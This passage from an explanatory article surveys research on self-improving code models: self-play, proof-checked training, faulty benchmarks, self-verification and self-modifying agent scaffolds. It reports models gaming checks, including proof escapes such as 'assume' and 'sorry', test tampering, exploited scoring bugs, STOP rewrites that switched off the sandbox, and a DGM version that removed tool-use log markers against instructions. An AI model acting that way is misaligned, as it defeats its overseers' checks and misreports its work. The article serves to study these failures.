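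The proposer's instructions also affected training. When Wei and colleagues simply asked it to introduce bugs, it tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Training improved when they told it to remove large pieces of code, and improved most when they also told it to undo past changes from the project's history. The researchers found this better strategy themselves and wrote it into the prompt.

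*Towards Self-Improving Language Models for Code Generation* describes an attempt to train models to program without any human-written code. The models are small and start with random weights. A search guided by the model finds solutions to programming problems, the model trains on those solutions, and the improved model makes the search more efficient. The researchers still designed the search and varied the difficulty of the problems, and their models were much smaller than those people use for programming.

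### Proof as the check

Tests cover only some inputs, so a training loop can reward programs that fail on the others. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) instead used Verus, a system for proving that programs written in Rust meet their specifications.

In their filter-and-train loop, a proposer writes specifications, and a solver tries ten times to write a program for each. The solver must also supply the statements the proof needs. For the repaired `largest`, one of these would be that `best` is always among the numbers seen so far. The solver trains on one accepted program per specification. The proposer then sees which specifications were easy, hard or impossible for the solver and writes more at each level.

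Like other proof checkers, Verus may reject a correct program if it can't complete the proof. Wilf and colleagues therefore filtered out rejected programs instead of using reinforcement learning, which could have penalised the correct ones.

They trained a model with 3 billion weights, starting from 274 specifications that came from human-written problems. These are its success rates, in percent on a single attempt, on two benchmarks that it hadn't practised on:

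| Method | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, no training | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| Filter-and-train on the 274 specifications | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| The full loop with new specifications | 25.3 | 16.2 |
| The full loop without proof checking | 11.3 | 7.8 |

Training on unchecked programs cut the success rate by more than half on both benchmarks. Removing the difficulty labels from the proposer's prompt reduced scores by only about 6% on average, and controlling the difficulty of problems also helped only modestly in the other two systems.

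Wilf and colleagues report improvements of up to 9.6 times over other methods. That figure comes from a different experiment, in which the loop started from the specifications of the MBPP test problems. The model never saw human-written solutions to those problems, but it practised on them before being tested on them. It scored 36.8%, against 3.8% for filter-and-train without new specifications. In the table, where the test problems were outside the practice set, it scored 2.3 times as high as that method on MBPP and 1.5 times as high on HumanEval.

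Repeating the loop helped even when the total number of new specifications stayed the same. With 1,000 new specifications, the success rate on a third benchmark was 21.0% when the proposer wrote them all in one round, and 42.3% when it wrote them over five rounds with training in between. The model again practised on the benchmark's own specifications, but it did so in both cases, so that alone doesn't explain the difference. This is good evidence that an improved solver can produce better training material for the next round, but it doesn't show how many rounds would keep helping.

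### Can models write the proofs?

In a loop based on proofs, the model learns nothing from problems that it can't prove. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how large this obstacle is, using specifications for 77 textbook algorithms in three languages: Dafny, Verus and Lean. Dafny automates much of the proof, Verus also requires the model to handle details of Rust, and Lean requires the model to construct more of the proof itself.

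Models could revise their work after reading the checker's error messages. The first number in each pair below is the percentage of problems for which the checker accepted a program. The second is the percentage for which a language model also judged that the accepted program used the requested algorithm.

| Model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, up to 8 revisions | 49.4 / 42.9 | 14.3 / 11.7 | 23.4 / 11.7 |
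| Gemini-3 Flash, up to 15 revisions | 55.8 / 40.3 | 26.0 / 24.7 | 9.1 / 7.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, ten runs of up to 15 revisions | 44.2 / 28.6 | 13.0 / 10.4 | 26.0 / 14.3 |

Stronger models have appeared since, so these percentages probably understate what current models can do. The models tested did fairly well on sorting and simple data structures, but badly on algorithms for networks, where a proof has to account for the whole network. In Verus they often got stuck on syntax, and in Lean they cited theorems that don't exist.

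Gemini-3 Flash's success rate in Dafny nearly tripled over the 15 rounds of revision. GPT-OSS-120B stopped improving after about three rounds and did at least as well with fresh attempts. A training loop could use either method to find proofs, but it would still collect mostly examples of the easier algorithms.

The drop from the first number to the second shows that models can game even a proof checker. In Dafny, the checker accepted 43 of Gemini-3 Flash's programs, but 12 of those failed the second judgement. In Lean, it accepted 18 of GPT-5.3 Codex's programs, and 9 of those failed. Some of the failed programs used commands such as `assume` in Dafny or `sorry` in Lean, which make the checker accept a claim without proof, and a program that assumes a contradiction can "prove" anything.

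A filter can ban those commands with a simple text search. Other programs had valid proofs but used a simpler algorithm than the one requested. The checker was correct to accept them, because their specifications didn't require a particular algorithm. A specification of sorting, for example, usually covers only the result, so a slow method passes as easily as a fast one.

Specifications can also contain ordinary errors. The company Harmonic reported mistakes in 10% of Verina, another collection of proof problems. Experts wrote and reviewed AlgoVeri's specifications by hand, which makes the benchmark more trustworthy. But this would hardly be practical for a loop that needs tens of thousands of new specifications.

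### When tests reject good code or reward cheating

Most software has no formal specification, so training usually depends on tests. Problems in SWE-bench Verified come from real faults in 12 open-source Python projects. A model sees a description of the fault and the code before the repair, but not the tests. Its solution must pass tests that failed before the repair and others that check whether anything else broke. To build the collection in 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each candidate problem and selected 500.

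Even this didn't remove all the faulty tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, which reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved reliably in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem. At least 59.4% of the 138 had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

That percentage doesn't apply to the whole collection, because the audit covered problems that models kept failing, and faulty tests make such failures more likely. The audit found about 82 problems with faulty tests, which is at least 16% of the 500. It was unlikely to include problems whose tests accept wrong solutions, because models tend to pass those. The audit therefore shows that the tests' true accept rate was too low on many problems, but provides little evidence about their false accept rate.

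These faults probably don't overturn the result of Self-play SWE-RL, because both training methods were evaluated on the same tests and self-play also scored higher on SWE-Bench Pro, the collection that OpenAI now recommends. But the faults make the absolute scores hard to interpret.

A model can also cheat by tampering with the tests so that they pass. If the reward depends only on the test result, the attempt still counts as a success.

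### What a model learns from a faulty check

If faulty tests reject every attempt, the model learns nothing from the problem. The effect is worse when the tests accept some correct programs and reject others. Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a list, the description doesn't mention empty lists, and the tests require `None` for an empty list. A program that reports an error instead may be equally sensible, but reinforcement learning will make the model less likely to write it. The model learns to guess what the test author had in mind. OpenAI describes this kind of mismatch in SWE-bench, where many descriptions have several reasonable readings and the tests allow only one.

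False acceptances can teach the model to cheat. If honest attempts at a hard problem succeed 5% of the time and attempts to tamper with the tests succeed 50% of the time, tampering earns ten times as much reward per attempt. This is true even if the tests perfectly separate honest successes from honest failures. If 1% of the attempts in a filter-and-train loop tampered with the tests, about 9% of the accepted examples would come from tampering.

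Rad and colleagues' prediction that errors die out assumes that all wrong programs are equally likely to pass, and tampering breaks that assumption. Tampering also gives the most advantage on hard problems, where honest attempts rarely succeed. Self-play could make this worse, because Absolute Zero and Self-play SWE-RL both give the proposer the highest reward for problems with a low success rate. The proposer would therefore be highly rewarded for a problem that the solver passes only by occasionally cheating.

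Most of the fixes researchers have tried block a particular trick. Self-play SWE-RL restores the original test files before judging a repair, so the solver gains nothing by editing them. It also deletes the project's stored history, where the solver could otherwise look up the undamaged code. Absolute Zero forbids programs from using certain system functions, and it runs each proposed program twice to exclude those whose results vary. Two runs don't catch every such program. One that gives the same answer 90% of the time and a second answer the other 10% would produce matching results in 82% of cases.

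Wei and colleagues also worked out how a very capable proposer could defeat their own system. It could hide code that makes the program fail at random 80% of the time, then make the whole project too confusing for the solver to find that code. The solver would learn nothing and would succeed about 20% of the time whatever it did, which is close to the success rate that gives the proposer the most reward. Requiring repeatable results wouldn't help, because the failures could depend on the exact text of the solver's code instead of on chance.

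A proposer could also stop progress more simply, by always setting the same kind of problem and making it slightly longer each time, such as multiplication with more and more digits. Chess and Go don't have this weakness, because a player can win only by playing better. Wei and colleagues recommend basing the problems on a large variety of real repositories and stopping the proposer's training before it finds these strategies.

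## What happens when the model does the checking itself?

Most software has no formal specification and few tests, so a model that could learn from its own verdicts would have far more to practise on. But when checking, it may overlook the same mistakes it overlooked when writing. Researchers have studied this less with code than with mathematics and logic puzzles, where known answers let them measure how often the model's verdicts are wrong.

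### What a model's own verdicts are worth

Song and colleagues, who defined the generation-verification gap, measured it for 21 models on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Each model wrote 128 answers to every problem and judged each answer once. The experiment involved no training, so the gap measures only the value of the checking.

The gaps were small. In one method, the model reasoned about each answer and scored it from 1 to 10, and the filter kept answers that scored at least 9. This raised accuracy by 1.0 point for a Qwen-1.5 model with 1.8 billion weights and by 2.9 points for one with 72 billion. The larger model was already right 75% of the time, and the smaller one 33%, so the larger model had less room to improve. Going by these averages, filtering achieved about 11% of the possible gain for the larger model and 1.5% for the smaller one.

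In models that had only been through pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text, this relative gap grew with the computation spent on that training. Song and colleagues conjecture that it grows in proportion to the logarithm of the computation, so each doubling adds about the same amount. They didn't find the pattern in two of the three families of instruction-following models they tested, which is the kind of model most people use.

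Results also depended on how the model was asked for a verdict. When the filter used the probability the model gave to the word "Correct", one setting raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 7.4 points but lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's by 5.6, though both were from the same family. Different methods often disagreed about the same answers, and keeping only the answers that passed every method generally worked better than relying on one.

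Filtering didn't help on some tasks. On trivia questions, it changed accuracy by less than 1 point at every model size, even though the largest Qwen-2 model was right only 41% of the time. A model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise the right answer either. For the same reason, a model probably can't catch some of its programming mistakes, such as calling a library function by the wrong name, although running the program would reveal them.

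More surprisingly, the smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing from checking their own solutions to 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles, even though this only requires looking for repeated numbers in rows, columns and blocks. The 72-billion-weight model solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering added 17 points. So some models can be bad at checking a task that is easy to check in theory. Song and colleagues suspect that during pre-training the smaller models had seen plenty of mathematics being checked, but little sudoku.

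### Repeating the loop

Song and colleagues then trained Qwen-1.5 models on the answers each had accepted, and repeated the process. On GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models with 7 to 72 billion weights. The gap vanished after one round with the method based on the word "Correct".

The loop also reduced the variety of answers. The 7-billion-weight model became more likely to solve a problem on a single attempt, but its coverage over many attempts fell because it stopped solving some problems that it used to solve occasionally. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's verdicts with the correct answers, and coverage no longer fell. When the 72-billion-weight model did the checking, coverage fell again. Even the stronger checker accepted some wrong answers, and training made the model repeat them, as convincing errors should.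 The lost coverage would also hamper a later round with an outside check.

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) compared self-checks directly with true answers in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*. They used logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The solver has to work out who is which from people's statements, and the puzzles get harder as the number of people grows.

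Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 4 billion weights, judged each of its own answers several times, and the researchers kept only those on which its verdicts mostly agreed. They then used preference training, which takes pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. The model practised on puzzles with two or three people. These are its scores in percent, with the best setting for the second and third self-checked rounds:

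| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 31.0 | 10.3 | 31.0 |
| One self-checked round | 70.9 | 45.4 | 17.5 | 40.7 |
| Two self-checked rounds | 74.2 | 46.9 | 20.3 | 43.3 |
| Three self-checked rounds | 75.2 | 49.6 | 19.7 | 44.1 |
| One round with true answers | 78.4 | 52.6 | 21.4 | 46.6 |
| One self-checked round, then one with true answers | 82.4 | 58.6 | 30.2 | 53.2 |

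The first round produced about three quarters of the total gain from self-checking. A second self-checked round added 2.6 points, but a round with true answers in its place added 12.5, so the model could still learn much more from true answers than from its own verdicts. The third self-checked round scored 0.8 points higher, but it may have added nothing, since that difference is well within the variation between runs, and two other settings for that round scored below the second round.

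The shortfall depended on the model and the method. A 12-billion-weight Gemma model that revised its answers using its own feedback reached 52.8%, close to the 53.6% it reached with true answers. A 1-billion-weight model improved only from 7.8% to 8.4% with single-round self-checking. On more realistic reasoning tasks, Qi and colleagues found modest gains and some losses.

An outside check can keep a loop going for longer. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026), a code-writing model trained only on programs that launched cleanly when run. Each round's gain added to the last, and coverage with 32 attempts per task rose from 84% to 100% on 25 tasks kept out of training. A strict version of the check worked better with 8 candidate programs than a looser one did with 32. Launching cleanly is much easier than working correctly, but a measure that the check didn't select for also improved.

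### Letting the model write the tests

For code, a model can check itself by writing tests. Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Solve and Verify*, built a system called Sol-Ver that trains one model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write both programs and tests. It works in four steps:

1. The model invents programming problems, using snippets of open-source code for inspiration. This produced about 103,000 problems.
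2. It writes several programs for each problem. It also writes test inputs and predicts the right output for each, reasoning through it several times and taking the most common result.
3. A computer runs the programs on the tests. If any program passes all the tests for its problem, the system treats both that program and the tests as correct.
4. The model trains on these programs and tests. Preference training follows, with passing programs preferred to failing ones and the agreed outputs preferred to the model's other predictions.

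The model generates the expected outputs, so this is still a self-check, and a program and its tests may contain the same mistake. The problems can also be faulty. One example in the paper asks for the longest string in a list but also says to return nothing if the strings have different lengths. A program that follows this instruction can return a string only when all of them are equally long.

Lin and colleagues chose tests with varied outputs so that a function couldn't pass by always returning the same value, which is one obvious way to game the check.

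Before training, the model was worse at writing tests than at writing code, the opposite of what the argument for self-improvement assumes. On MBPP, it wrote a correct program for 38.6% of problems but a fully correct set of tests for only 18.6%. Reasoning and voting raised the rate for tests to 31.4%. Even then, using the tests to choose among several programs solved only 35.0% of problems, below the 38.6% from a single program. Part of that drop may have come from sampling, because the single program was built from the model's most likely choice at each step and the others were sampled at random.

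Training nevertheless improved both skills. These are the percentages at the start and after each round:

| Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, MBPP | 38.6 | 40.8 | 40.8 | 41.0 |
| Problems solved, LiveCodeBench | 18.2 | 26.0 | 26.4 | 27.2 |
| Expected outputs correct, MBPP | 42.7 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 51.8 |
| Expected outputs correct, LiveCodeBench | 20.1 | 37.1 | 40.7 | 41.5 |
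| Flawed programs accepted, MBPP | 12.8 | 10.3 | 10.1 | 9.6 |
| Flawed programs accepted, LiveCodeBench | 20.8 | 19.3 | 19.1 | 18.6 |

The first round produced 7.7 of the 9.0 points gained in coding on LiveCodeBench and 2.2 of the 2.4 gained on MBPP. The paper divides gains by final scores to get its headline figure, an average relative improvement of 19.6%. This understates the result on LiveCodeBench, where the gain was 49% of the starting score.

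The model's tests improved more than its code did. A correct program passes a test only if the test's expected output is right, so at the start, a typical test the model wrote for a LiveCodeBench problem would have accepted a correct program about 20% of the time. The false accept rate was 21%. If the two figures are comparable, these tests didn't help distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. After three rounds, the figures were about 42% and 19%. The loop could probably start because the problems the model invented were easier than LiveCodeBench's.

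One invented problem asks how many whole minutes there are in a given number of seconds. For 3,781 seconds, the expected answer in the model's test was 3 after the first round, 61 after the second, and 63, which is correct, after the third. A wrong test like the first would have rejected every correct program, making the problem useless for training. A wrong test can do more harm when it matches a wrong program, because the model then trains on both.

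CURE, another system from 2025, also trains a coder and a tester together. Joint training lets the tests adapt as the programs change, but the tests can still contain the same mistakes as the programs. Other research from 2025 found that tests written by models tend to miss the kinds of bugs that people make. This is a bigger problem for checking code written by people than for self-training, where the programs being tested contain the model's own kinds of bugs.

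### Does the checker improve with the writer?

A self-checking loop could go further if learning to write code also made the model a better judge. Sol-Ver can't show whether this happens, because it trains both skills. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the two skills separately on mathematics. They used Qwen2.5 models of three sizes and 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. One copy of each model was rewarded for solving problems, and another only for judging its own solutions correctly.

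The first three columns of figures below show how often each model correctly judged solutions written by another model. The last two show its average score when solving problems from six mathematics benchmarks. All are percentages.

| Model | Judging, before training | Judging, after practice at solving | Judging, after practice at judging | Solving, after practice at solving | Solving, after practice at judging |
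|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 | 20.2 | 21.7 |
| 3 billion weights | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 | 28.5 | 29.5 |
| 7 billion weights | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 | 38.9 | 38.4 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't bring a matching improvement in judging. Results for the two smaller models support this, but the 7-billion-weight model improved at judging almost as much from practice at solving as from practice at judging. A safer conclusion is that practice at solving improves judging unreliably.

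Models that practiced judging solutions ended up about as good at solving problems as models that practiced solving them. They also wrote shorter solutions, with the 7-billion-weight model using only about a quarter as much text. But matching practice at solving wasn't hard if that practice achieved little. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the smallest model scored 52.2% before training, 54.2% after practice at solving and 55.2% after practice at judging, with each final answer chosen by a vote among 32.

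Practice at judging answers may help a model solve problems because it can judge an answer by solving the problem itself and comparing the two. Rewarding correct verdicts may therefore also reward correct solving. If this explains the result, it may not carry over to code, where a model can often reject a program by finding one bug without knowing how to write a correct version.

Alternating between the two kinds of practice gave the smallest and largest models their highest average scores, 22.7% and 40.3%. The middle model averaged 29.4% with this method. The experiment shows that one skill can help the other. But the rewards for judging came from reference answers, so it doesn't show that a model can learn both skills without outside information.

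Qi and colleagues saw checking improve in a closed loop. After one round of training on its own preferred solutions, Gemma 3 4B judged solutions to the logic puzzles more accurately, although it hadn't trained on verdicts. That makes it harder to blame the plateau on the checker's failure to improve. The checker probably improved too slowly, or kept accepting the errors that mattered most.

### Teaching a checker with reference solutions

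A model often can't find the flaw in a plausible solution, but may find it when given a correct solution for comparison. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, used this difference to train a checker. One copy of the model reads an attempted solution alongside the reference solution and gives a verdict and a diagnosis. A second copy reads only the attempt. Training makes the second copy's responses more like the first's and rewards correct verdicts. After training, the checker works without reference solutions.

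This avoids the circularity of a model learning from its own verdicts, because the reference solutions supply information the model lacked. If the skill carries over to new problems, people need to provide solutions only for the training problems.

The main experiments used Qwen3-8B and mathematics problems that it solved in fewer than a fifth of its attempts. The model wrote a solution, the checker criticised it, and the model revised it, for up to 20 rounds. With an untrained checker, the final success rate was 20.6%. The trained checker raised it to 27.4%. Qwen3-32B, which is four times larger, achieved 17.8% in single attempts. On problems that Qwen3-8B had never solved in 32 attempts, its success rate with the trained checker was 5.5%.

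The difference was larger on science questions. On those that Qwen3-8B sometimes solved, its success rate was 11.5% without checking, 11.4% when it checked its own work without being trained to, and 42.4% with a trained checker.

Wu and Raghunathan also found that the untrained checker's scores rose from one revision to the next while accuracy stayed flat. The revisions were making wrong solutions more convincing. Rewarding the checker only for correct verdicts helped very little, much as in the diagnostic run before Arbiter. Even when the researchers supplied true verdicts, the trained checker's diagnoses led to better revisions than the untrained checker's, so training had improved the diagnoses as well as the verdicts.

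They then asked whether a good checker could improve the writer's weights. They started with a version of Qwen3-8B that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning and trained it to solve problems over several attempts with feedback from the checker. The reward still depended on whether the last answer matched the known answer. On problems that the original model sometimes solved, the first-attempt success rate without feedback rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. The same amount of additional ordinary reinforcement learning brought no gain.

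Most of this improvement didn't require the trained checker. Across both sets of mathematics problems, first-attempt success rose from 23.7% to 31.2% after training with the trained checker's feedback, and to 29.8% when the model gave itself feedback without having seen any reference solutions. The gap was wider after 20 rounds of revision, when success reached 43.3% with the trained checker and 39.4% with self-feedback. Practice at revising may therefore help even when the criticism is mediocre, as long as the reward is based on known answers.

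Wu and Raghunathan trained the writer in this way only once, so the results don't show how many rounds would help. They leave code as an open question, though the method would suit it in principle, because many programming problems come with a reference program or a failing test that could show the first copy where the bug is.

### Gains without any checking

A model can also get better at coding by training on its own unchecked programs. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, had models write one program for each of about 10,000 contest problems. They removed only empty answers and single-line stubs, then trained each model on its own programs. Qwen3-30B-Instruct rose from 42.4% to 55.3% on LiveCodeBench v6. The other five models gained between 2.1 and 7.5 points.

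The explanation is probably how a model chooses each piece of text. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature T, the model picks a piece with a probability proportional to its original probability raised to the power 1/T. If two pieces have probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 2 changes them to 75% and 25%, while a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 99% and 1%.

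A model writing code needs different amounts of randomness in different places. In the `largest` function, after `for n in`, almost anything other than `numbers` would be a mistake. Zhang and colleagues call such a position a lock. At the start of the function, the model could reasonably begin a loop, sort the list or call Python's built-in `max`. They call this a fork. A low temperature prevents mistakes at locks but limits the options at forks, and a high temperature does the reverse.

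The training programs came from sampling at a chosen temperature, usually with the least likely pieces cut off. Training on them taught the model to give stray pieces less probability at locks while keeping several good options at forks. Changing the temperature of the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct never raised its score above 43.5%. After training, its coverage over five attempts also rose, from 53.5% to 71.6%, whereas Song and colleagues saw coverage over many attempts fall.

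In an extreme test, Zhang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 2 without excluding unlikely tokens. About 62% of the outputs contained no code, and many others turned into gibberish partway through. Training the model on these outputs still raised its score to 48.1%, a gain that learning from correct programs can hardly explain.

The 12.9-point improvement may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers explored settings on the same benchmark. The best run they report from that search reached 49.7%. On an older and larger set of LiveCodeBench problems, the gain was 8.5 points. The researchers trained each model only once, so they did not test whether the gains would continue over several rounds.

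Still, a model that improves after training on programs it accepted may have improved for reasons unrelated to its verdicts. To measure what checking adds, researchers need to train a second copy on an equal number of unchecked programs, sampled with the same settings. Wilf and colleagues made a similar comparison in their experiments with proofs, and most of the gain on MBPP disappeared without checking.

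Sol-Ver has a partial comparison of this kind. In one version of its preference training, the preferred program in each pair had to pass only some of the model's tests instead of all of them. This gave twice as many pairs but worse results. After the first round, the model solved 36.0% of MBPP problems and 22.4% of LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 40.8% and 26.0% under the strict rule.

But most of Sol-Ver's gain on LiveCodeBench, 6.6 points, came before that, when the model simply trained on the programs and tests it had accepted. Zhang and colleagues gained 3.5 points on LiveCodeBench v6 by training the instruction-following version of the same Llama model on unchecked programs. The models and problem sets differ too much to subtract one figure from the other, but some of Sol-Ver's 6.6 points may not have come from checking.

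## Can a coding agent improve the program that runs it?

A model can also benefit from its own code without training, by rewriting its scaffold. If the new scaffold helps it program better, its next rewrite may be better too. The loop still needs a verifier to decide which rewrites to keep.

### From proof to test scores

The strictest way to check a program's change to its own code is to require a proof that the change helps. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after finding such a proof. The name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed formal statements that refer to themselves.

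The machine starts with a problem solver and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe the hardware, its own initial code, what is known of its environment, and a utility function u, such as the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The proof searcher tries out new programs and proofs until it can prove that

u(switch to the new program now) > u(keep running the current code).

The machine then runs the new program, which may replace any part of the old one, including the proof searcher. The right-hand side includes the value of searching longer and finding an even better rewrite, so the proof also shows that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal in this sense, provided the axioms are consistent.

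The machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove. Some proofs should be easy, such as showing that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth a moment's work. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for proving facts about what programs do, but Schmidhuber argued that this matters little for a machine that will face only a limited number of events in its lifetime.

Language models present a more basic obstacle, because nobody has axioms that predict how a model will respond to a new prompt or tool. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool for running tests, which sounds useful but may confuse an agent if the tool was designed for a different setup. Later systems therefore try each change and measure the result on a benchmark. This makes self-modification practical, but a change that scores well on some tasks may not help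 on others or make later changes better.

### An improver that improves itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, reduced the idea to a short loop. An improver is a program that receives a solution to some task, a utility function that scores solutions, and access to a language model. It returns what should be a better solution. People wrote the first one, the seed improver, which asks the model for several new versions and returns the one with the highest score. In simplified form, the method is:

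```python
def seed_improver(utility, solution, model):
    candidates = ask_for_better_versions(model, solution, utility)
    return max(candidates, key=utility)

improver = seed_improver
for _ in range(rounds):
    improver = improver(meta_utility, improver, model)
```

In the last line, the current improver receives its own source code as the solution to improve. The meta-utility scores an improver I by the quality of the solutions it produces:

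meta-utility(I) = average over tasks of u(I(u, s, L)),

where s is the starting solution to a task, u is that task's utility function and L is the language model.

The main task was to find a hidden pattern in strings of ten bits. Each string's label shows whether the number of 1s in certain unknown positions is odd or even, and a few labels are wrong. Average accuracy on new instances rose after one to three rounds of self-improvement with GPT-4, but fell with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, an open model. Only 3 of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained at least 3%.

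GPT-3.5 scored 65% on the task itself with the seed improver, compared with 61% for GPT-4, whose more complex programs often ran out of time. But GPT-3.5 made mistakes when rewriting the improver. One of its strategies replaced random strings in the code, with a low probability for each line. This often left a short solution intact but damaged the longer improver, which then had to carry out the next round.

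GPT-4 proposed several well-known search methods, such as keeping the best few solutions and developing each one further. Zelikman and colleagues took one of the better improvers, after four rounds, and tried it on five other tasks. These are the scores in percent:

| Task | Seed improver | Improved improver |
|---|---|---|
| String puzzle from a programming contest | 44.3 | 56.7 |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6 | 22.1 |
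| Satisfying logical formulas | 21.2 | 75.1 |
| Splitting a network in two | 58.7 | 74.2 |
| The bit pattern without wrong labels | 59.3 | 81.7 |

While rewriting the improver, the model saw only a template with blanks for the task and solution, so the improved program was a better general search method. However, Zelikman and colleagues didn't think such scaffolds were better than those made by experts.

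The loop also selected programs that exploited weaknesses in the scoring. Before the researchers strictly enforced limits on the number of model calls, programs that ignored the limits scored higher, so the improver kept them. Some programs reached an "accuracy" above 1000% by returning their predictions in an array of the wrong shape, which inflated the scoring code's count of matches between predictions and answers. For example, comparing a column of 50 predictions with a row of 50 answers checks every prediction against every answer, which makes 2,500 comparisons. If half of them match, dividing by 50 gives a score of 2,500%.

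Some rewrites also switched off the sandbox. A simple text search flagged 42 of 10,000 rewrites by GPT-4 and 12 of 10,000 by GPT-3.5. Adding a warning to the code didn't lower the rate. In code comments, the model gave reasons such as efficiency, and nothing in them suggested that it was trying to do harm.

### Keeping an archive of versions

STOP keeps only one improver at a time, so a bad round can spoil the next. The Darwin Gödel Machine, or DGM, keeps an archive of coding agents instead. It starts with a single agent that can run commands and edit files, and each round has five steps:

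1. The system chooses a parent from the archive, favouring versions that score well and have few offspring.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds that feature to its own code, which creates a new version.
4. The new version attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts about 50 more, and on SWE-bench Verified the strongest versions go on to a total of 200.
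5. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

A similar rule for choosing parents appears in Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, which describes the system's successor. If a is a version's score, m the average score of the top three, and n the number of its working offspring, the chance of selection is proportional to

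1/(1 + e^(−10(a − m))) × 1/(1 + n).

A version that scores exactly m and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5. One that scores 10 points higher but has four offspring gets 0.15, so the system is more than three times as likely to choose the lower-scoring version.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks used in the search, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, its score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores tends to favour a score that was raised by luck, which may explain part of this difference.

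Most of the useful changes were practical. The agent had previously handled whole files, but could now view part of a file and replace a particular piece of text. It also began making several attempts at a task and using a model to choose the best. This second change is selection by self-check, which the search rediscovered and built into the scaffold.

Two comparison runs tested what the design contributed. In one, the original agent wrote every change, rather than the improved versions. Its scores rose at first and then levelled off. In the other, the system kept only the latest working version, so one bad change made further progress harder. The full system beat both on both benchmarks. In its most successful lineage on SWE-bench, two versions scored below their parents, but later versions scored higher than all of these.

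The search was expensive. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, with substantial charges for using the models.

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to reduce how often agents falsely claimed to have used tools. The scoring detected these false claims using log markers that recorded real tool use. One version removed the markers, against its instructions, and got a high score because the false claims could no longer be detected.

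### Judging a version by its descendants

The DGM relies on the assumption that an agent that scores better on coding tasks will also be better at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on the DGM and on SICA, another coding agent that edits its own code. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes SICA as the first coding agent in which the same program both does the tasks and rewrites itself.

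For each version in a finished search, Wang and colleagues compared the measure the system used to choose parents with the best score among that version's descendants. The two were weakly correlated, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The DGM's correlation was 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot, and SICA's was 0.44 and 0.27. Some high-scoring agents had descendants that made little progress, while some weaker agents had more successful descendants.

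Their own system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine or HGM, judges a version by its whole clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. It adds up the results of every member:

clade score = tasks passed by the clade / tasks attempted by the clade.

Suppose version A passes 30 of 60 tasks, but its three offspring pass only 20, 18 and 22. Version B passes 24, and its offspring pass 30, 33 and 33. A scores higher than B, but A's clade (A and its offspring together) scores 37.5% against 50% for B's, so HGM would usually develop B further. HGM scores a version without offspring on its own results alone.

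The clade score correlated with later success at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. Wang and colleagues left the branch with the best descendant out of the calculation so that the score didn't already include the result it was meant to predict. These correlations give more weight to versions with more test results. Without that weighting, the clade score's correlation on SWE-bench was 0.51, only slightly higher than 0.41 for the DGM and 0.44 for SICA.

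They also proved that a system that knew the true long-term value of each clade could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable and that searching for proofs uses no resources. But nobody can know a clade's true value without seeing how its future descendants perform, so the theorem explains why the clade score is a sensible guide but doesn't show that HGM's choices are optimal.

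HGM also allocates tests differently from the DGM, which gives each new version a batch of tests even if it keeps failing them. HGM picks one version and one task for each test. It creates a new version only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of existing versions, which allows about 55 versions after 800 tests.

In a comparison with the same starting agent and up to 800 tests, these were the scores of the final agents in percent, and the processor time set aside for the search in hours:

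| System | SWE-bench score | SWE-bench hours | Polyglot score | Polyglot hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0 | | 20.3 | |
| SICA | 50.0 | did not finish | 25.4 | 572 |
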